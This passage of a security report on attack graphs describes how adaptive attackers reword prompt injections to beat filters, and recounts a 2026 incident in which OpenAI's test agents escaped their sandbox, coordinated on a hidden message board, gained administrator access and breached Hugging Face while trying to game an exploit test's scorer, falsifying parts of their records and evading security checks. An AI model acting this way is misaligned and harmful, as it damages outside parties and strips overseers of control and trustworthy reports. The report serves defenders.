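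A level-2 attacker could exploit the assistant's expectation. Suppose a naive attacker always targets the most valuable database, so the assistant always recommends protecting it. A level-2 attacker will anticipate this and target the second most valuable database, which is unguarded.

The participants tended to abandon a choice after it failed and repeat it after it succeeded. An attacker who noticed this habit could break through once, wait for the analyst to move on, and return to the same place. An assistant could warn analysts about the habit, but only if its designers expected attackers to exploit it.

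### Filters and attackers who adapt

Many agents depend on another kind of learned defender, an injection filter. This is usually a separate model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Developers often test a filter on a fixed set of known attacks and publish the share it stops.

Filters that do well in such tests have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Some filters that stopped nearly all of a fixed collection of attacks let through most of the attacks that testers designed against them. An adaptive attacker keeps rewording a blocked attack until a version gets through, and software can automate this search. In tests, RATION also stopped fewer attacks once an automated search had adapted them to it.

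The reason is the same as in the directory game. Training teaches a filter to recognise the attacks its developers collected, and the test measures how well it recognises similar ones. Developers can add newly discovered attacks to the training data, but an attacker can then search for wordings that the new version misses.

Suppose each new wording of an attack has an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test wordings in private, and has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works within 90 tries. The attacker can then send only that wording, so the defender sees no failed attempts. The attacker can also reuse it against every organisation that runs the same filter. Adding a second filter with the same success rate would raise the average number of tries from 20 to 400 if the two filters made independent mistakes, but software may still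 be able to run that many tests with little compute.

A filter's success rate therefore depends on how many wordings the attacker can try and whether the attacker can see the filter's decisions, so an analyst can't copy one fixed rate onto an edge. A useful test report would give the rate for several numbers of tries, such as 1, 100 and 10,000.

A fixed rate can also lead a company to choose the wrong mitigation. The company in the payment-file example could install the 95% filter or require a person to approve outgoing attachments. Against fixed attacks, the filter would lower the chance that the mail agent follows a hidden instruction from 0.3 to 0.015.

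| Mitigation | Chance of a leak, fixed attacks | Chance of a leak, attacker who has beaten the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| Filter | 0.108 | 0.262 |
| Human approval | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Assuming the fixed rate, the filter looks slightly better than human approval. But if more than about one attacker in eight can reliably get past the filter, human approval is better. Attackers can also adapt to a human reviewer by making the attachment look routine, but they can't practise on her in private, and each failed attempt gives her a chance to raise the alarm.

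## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not asked them to attack anyone outside the test, and each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. An attack graph drawn in advance would probably have shown these agents as equipment under test and someone else as the attacker.

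### A test that many agents couldn't pass

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string, called a flag, from the target program. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It turns off the usual safeguards during the test because they would hide what the model can do.

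ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an independent account of the break-in. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never intended to release it.

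### From shared notes to a break-in

The agents installed software through a shared package service inside OpenAI, which became their meeting place. The main events of 2026 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another in the package service, and some reach the internet |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service; staff trace an alert to the test but decide not to stop it |
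| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service fail; OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's production machines and copy private data and code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
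| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it when it published its disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The disclosure described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system, and Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

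METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

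Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but the attack had already slowed by then. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR couldn't find out why. The event is therefore only weak evidence that defenders can stop such an attack once it is under way.

### Why the agents wanted to know about the scorer

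METR concluded that most agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Early reports assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also describes a search for solutions.

According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

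METR also classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 agents showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. About 60 seemed mainly to want the scorer, and about 30 the solutions or records. The two accounts overlap because most agents showed interest in both.

These numbers are rough. The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and METR did not have time to check the model's classifications in detail.

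### What a graph drawn beforehand would have missed

Suppose an analyst had drawn OpenAI's test environment in June, using the assumptions that were common in the earlier cases. The graph would have been wrong in several ways, and a more complete inventory would have corrected only some of them:

| Likely assumption | What happened | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate environments can't communicate | About 1,200 agents used a message board | A better inventory |
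| Agents without direct internet access can't get out | They got out through the package service | A better inventory, with a hypothetical flaw in the service |
| The attacker starts outside | The workload under test became the attacker | A different attacker model |
| The attacker wants something valuable, such as money or customer data | Most agents wanted to learn about a scorer | A different attacker model |
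| Each attacker pursues its own success | Some agents gave up their own chances to help others | A different attacker model |

The message board is the clearest example of an inventory failure. Until early July, the agents all used the same credential for the package service, so Parisel's influence graph could have shown edges between them. But if the analyst had placed the whole test environment under one team, those edges would have scored below the threshold in his example and been left out of the graph.

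Listing permissions wouldn't have been enough either. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, it removed the shared credential from new workloads, but the agents soon found another way to leave messages. METR reports that this took only the permissions needed to install packages. An analyst would have had to ask what traces an agent's requests left and who could see them.

The route to the internet depended on flaws that nobody outside the test had known about, so no scanner would have listed them. With MulVAL's method of inserting a hypothetical flaw, an analyst could still have assumed that an agent could take over the package service, and the graph would have shown a path from every agent to the internet. By 5 July, the takeover was no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI had evidence of it.

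The agents' path ran partly through a computing environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had rented. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, who said that the customer had left the environment open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own isolation held. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face would normally have included that environment when mapping possible attack paths.

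#### Goals that come from the task

Even a list of every machine wouldn't have shown why an agent would attack. To work that out, the analyst has to treat the agent as a possible entry point even when no outsider has deceived it, and ask what would help it pass if it couldn't do the task as intended. For ExploitGym, that might include a copy of the solution, the scorer, the record of the agent's work and another agent with the same task. All of these could become goals in the graph.

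This method would have put OpenAI's scorer on the list, but probably not Hugging Face. Some agents thought that part of the scorer or their target programs might be hosted there, and METR couldn't determine whether they had good reason to think so. A defender can't predict every mistaken belief an agent might have about where something useful is kept, so limiting where the agent can go is safer than protecting only the places it seems likely to attack.

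The directory game also assumes a single, self-interested attacker, and this assumption fails when agents cooperate. METR describes agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results might help others. Many believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. A path can be worthwhile for a group even if no single agent would try it, so it is better to model the agents as one attacker with hundreds of attempts and a shared memory.

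#### Access that outlived the agents

The shared memory also made the repairs less effective. OpenAI's rebuild on 6 July erased the old message board, but the research model had been trained while that board and the earlier internet route existed. On 8 July, agents running that model set up a new board.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. The assumption that an attacker never loses a privilege was accurate here, even though the agents that first gained it were no longer running. A graph of such a system needs a node for the shared storage, because later agents can use whatever earlier agents leave there.

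### How personnel security treats insiders

Organisations already have methods for dealing with trusted people who turn against them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. An organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, and the insider exploits that access. The paper replaces "person" with "entity" so that the definition also covers AI.

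By this definition, the agents were insiders at OpenAI, where they misused a service they were allowed to use, but outsiders at Hugging Face, which had never trusted them with anything. Defending against the attack therefore calls for insider controls at OpenAI and ordinary defences at Hugging Face.

Martin and Mercer compare insiders on several traits, and most of them fit the event:

- **Intentionality** is whether the insider knows the action is illicit. METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, yet this rarely stopped them.
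- **External influence** is whether somebody else directs the insider. No hostile outsider did, but agents received assignments from other agents.
- **Covertness** is how far the insider hides its actions. The agents put a lot of work into deceiving the scorer and evading automated security checks, but METR found little reasoning about hiding from people.
- **Timing** is whether the harmful tendency appears before or after the insider joins. OpenAI found that agents shared information without approval in increasingly serious ways during training, so the tendency was there before the test.
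- **Access** covers both the rights an insider starts with and those it acquires. The agents started with few rights and acquired many.

Before trusting someone, organisations use personnel security measures such as checks on identity, work history and criminal records. Martin and Mercer suggest that tests of a model's honesty and ability could play a similar role for AI, and that a body such as AISI could keep records of wrongdoing. After trusting someone, organisations use measures such as monitoring and confidential ways for colleagues to report concerns.

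OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was vetting them. An employer can check an applicant's references without handing over the keys to the building, but a realistic test of an agent requires giving it tools, computing power and sometimes network access. The measures meant for trusted staff therefore have to be in place before the test begins.

### Where copies differ from colleagues

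The agents in this case looked for one another. Once they found the board, they asked for help, divided up work and passed on their notes before their runs ended. Martin and Mercer, by contrast, wrote in 2025 that AI systems generally don't interact with one another, and distinguished assigned teamwork from actively seeking company.

The agents also tended to make the same choice. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. A company with 533 employees would hardly expect nearly all of them to join a break-in within hours. Copies of one model can share a flaw, as the agents in the trip planner might, and these agents could also tell one another when to act.

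METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what other agents were doing, and none of them did so. Some of the agents thought that reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it. A reporting channel might therefore help a little, but a defender shouldn't rely on copies of a model to report each other. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check one another, which should make them less likely to share a flaw.

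But the copies didn't all behave the same way. One agent decided to avoid the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. Agents had different tasks and had read different messages, so some variation is unsurprising even when they share a model.

The analogy also understates some of the defender's advantages. A company with access to the model can test it a thousand times under slightly different conditions and read most of the reasoning that precedes its actions, which an employer can't do with a person. The company can also withdraw every copy of the model at once, although that stops the harmless work too.

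### How often agents exceed their scope

The Hugging Face case can't provide a general rate at which agents join an attack, because the rate depends on which agents are counted. METR says that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 or more, at most 6% used the main board. But over 90% of the agents already using it when the attack began joined in. Finding the board seems to have strongly affected whether an agent joined, although agents with impossible tasks were also more likely to look for one.

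AISI has reported a smaller set of incidents from its own cyber tests. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (8%), in which the agents had internet access and the usual safeguards were off. The 19 actions can't be treated as separate cases, because an agent that exceeds its scope once may do so again in the same run.

AISI's 8% isn't a rate for deployed agents. A cyber test asks an agent to attack something, so the agent has the tools and a reason to look for weaknesses. An agent that schedules meetings has much less reason to break into anything. The missing safeguards also matter. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That result comes from OpenAI's own models and test, so dividing AISI's 8% by 100 wouldn't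 give a reliable rate for deployed agents.

The rate is also uncertain for the conditions that AISI tested, because there were only 122 runs. A standard 95% interval is about 4% to 15%.

Even at a much lower rate, there could still be many incidents if companies run enough agents. At 0.08% per run, about 800 of every million runs would include an unsanctioned action. How serious that is depends on the actions, since visiting a forbidden website and taking over another company's servers would both count.

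In September, AISI published results from a simulation with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the real target depends on. No real systems were at risk, and OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse were turned off.

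Astra's rate was more than four times as high, but Astra wasn't necessarily more willing to exceed its scope. Completing an attack also takes skill, so both models could have tried equally often, with Astra succeeding more. The rate is still useful for an attack graph because it combines willingness and skill, which makes it closer to the probability used for an edge. A developer deciding whether to change the model's training or its permissions would also want to know how many attempts failed.

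### What OpenAI changed, and what it cost

OpenAI first responded by removing edges. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running, denied test workloads outbound network access and required each to run in its own virtual machine. It then removed the package service from the research environment. For the longer term, it is limiting connections to approved destinations and adding a second, independent layer of network controls, so that one failure doesn't open the whole path.

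These changes don't depend on predicting an agent's goal, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't use it to look for answers, the scorer or anything else. Some research needs web pages or software packages, so OpenAI still allows some workloads to use a controlled internet service. That service is the obvious place to look for the next path to the open internet.

OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of the reasoning that agents write down as they work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so a different incident would be a fairer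 test.

The agents' reasoning may be better evidence than the record of their actions. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of that record in about 7% of the transcripts, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Agents might be less candid if they knew a monitor was reading their reasoning. OpenAI is also adding decoys like the honeypots that Ngo studied.

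Much of the loss came from stopped work. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all workloads that used the research model's family, apart from one version that it found and stopped six days later. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk cyber tests needed new approval. OpenAI gives no monetary figure for these losses.

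Stopping one test in June would probably have been much less disruptive than the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to move through the network, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the importance of the messages when the tests resumed on 7 July.

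Better detection alone wouldn't have solved this problem, because the first alert had already led staff to the right test. OpenAI now plans to define which agent behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run. These rules will sometimes interrupt harmless tests, which is a drawback for a research company, but they give whoever receives the next alert a clear reason to stop the run.
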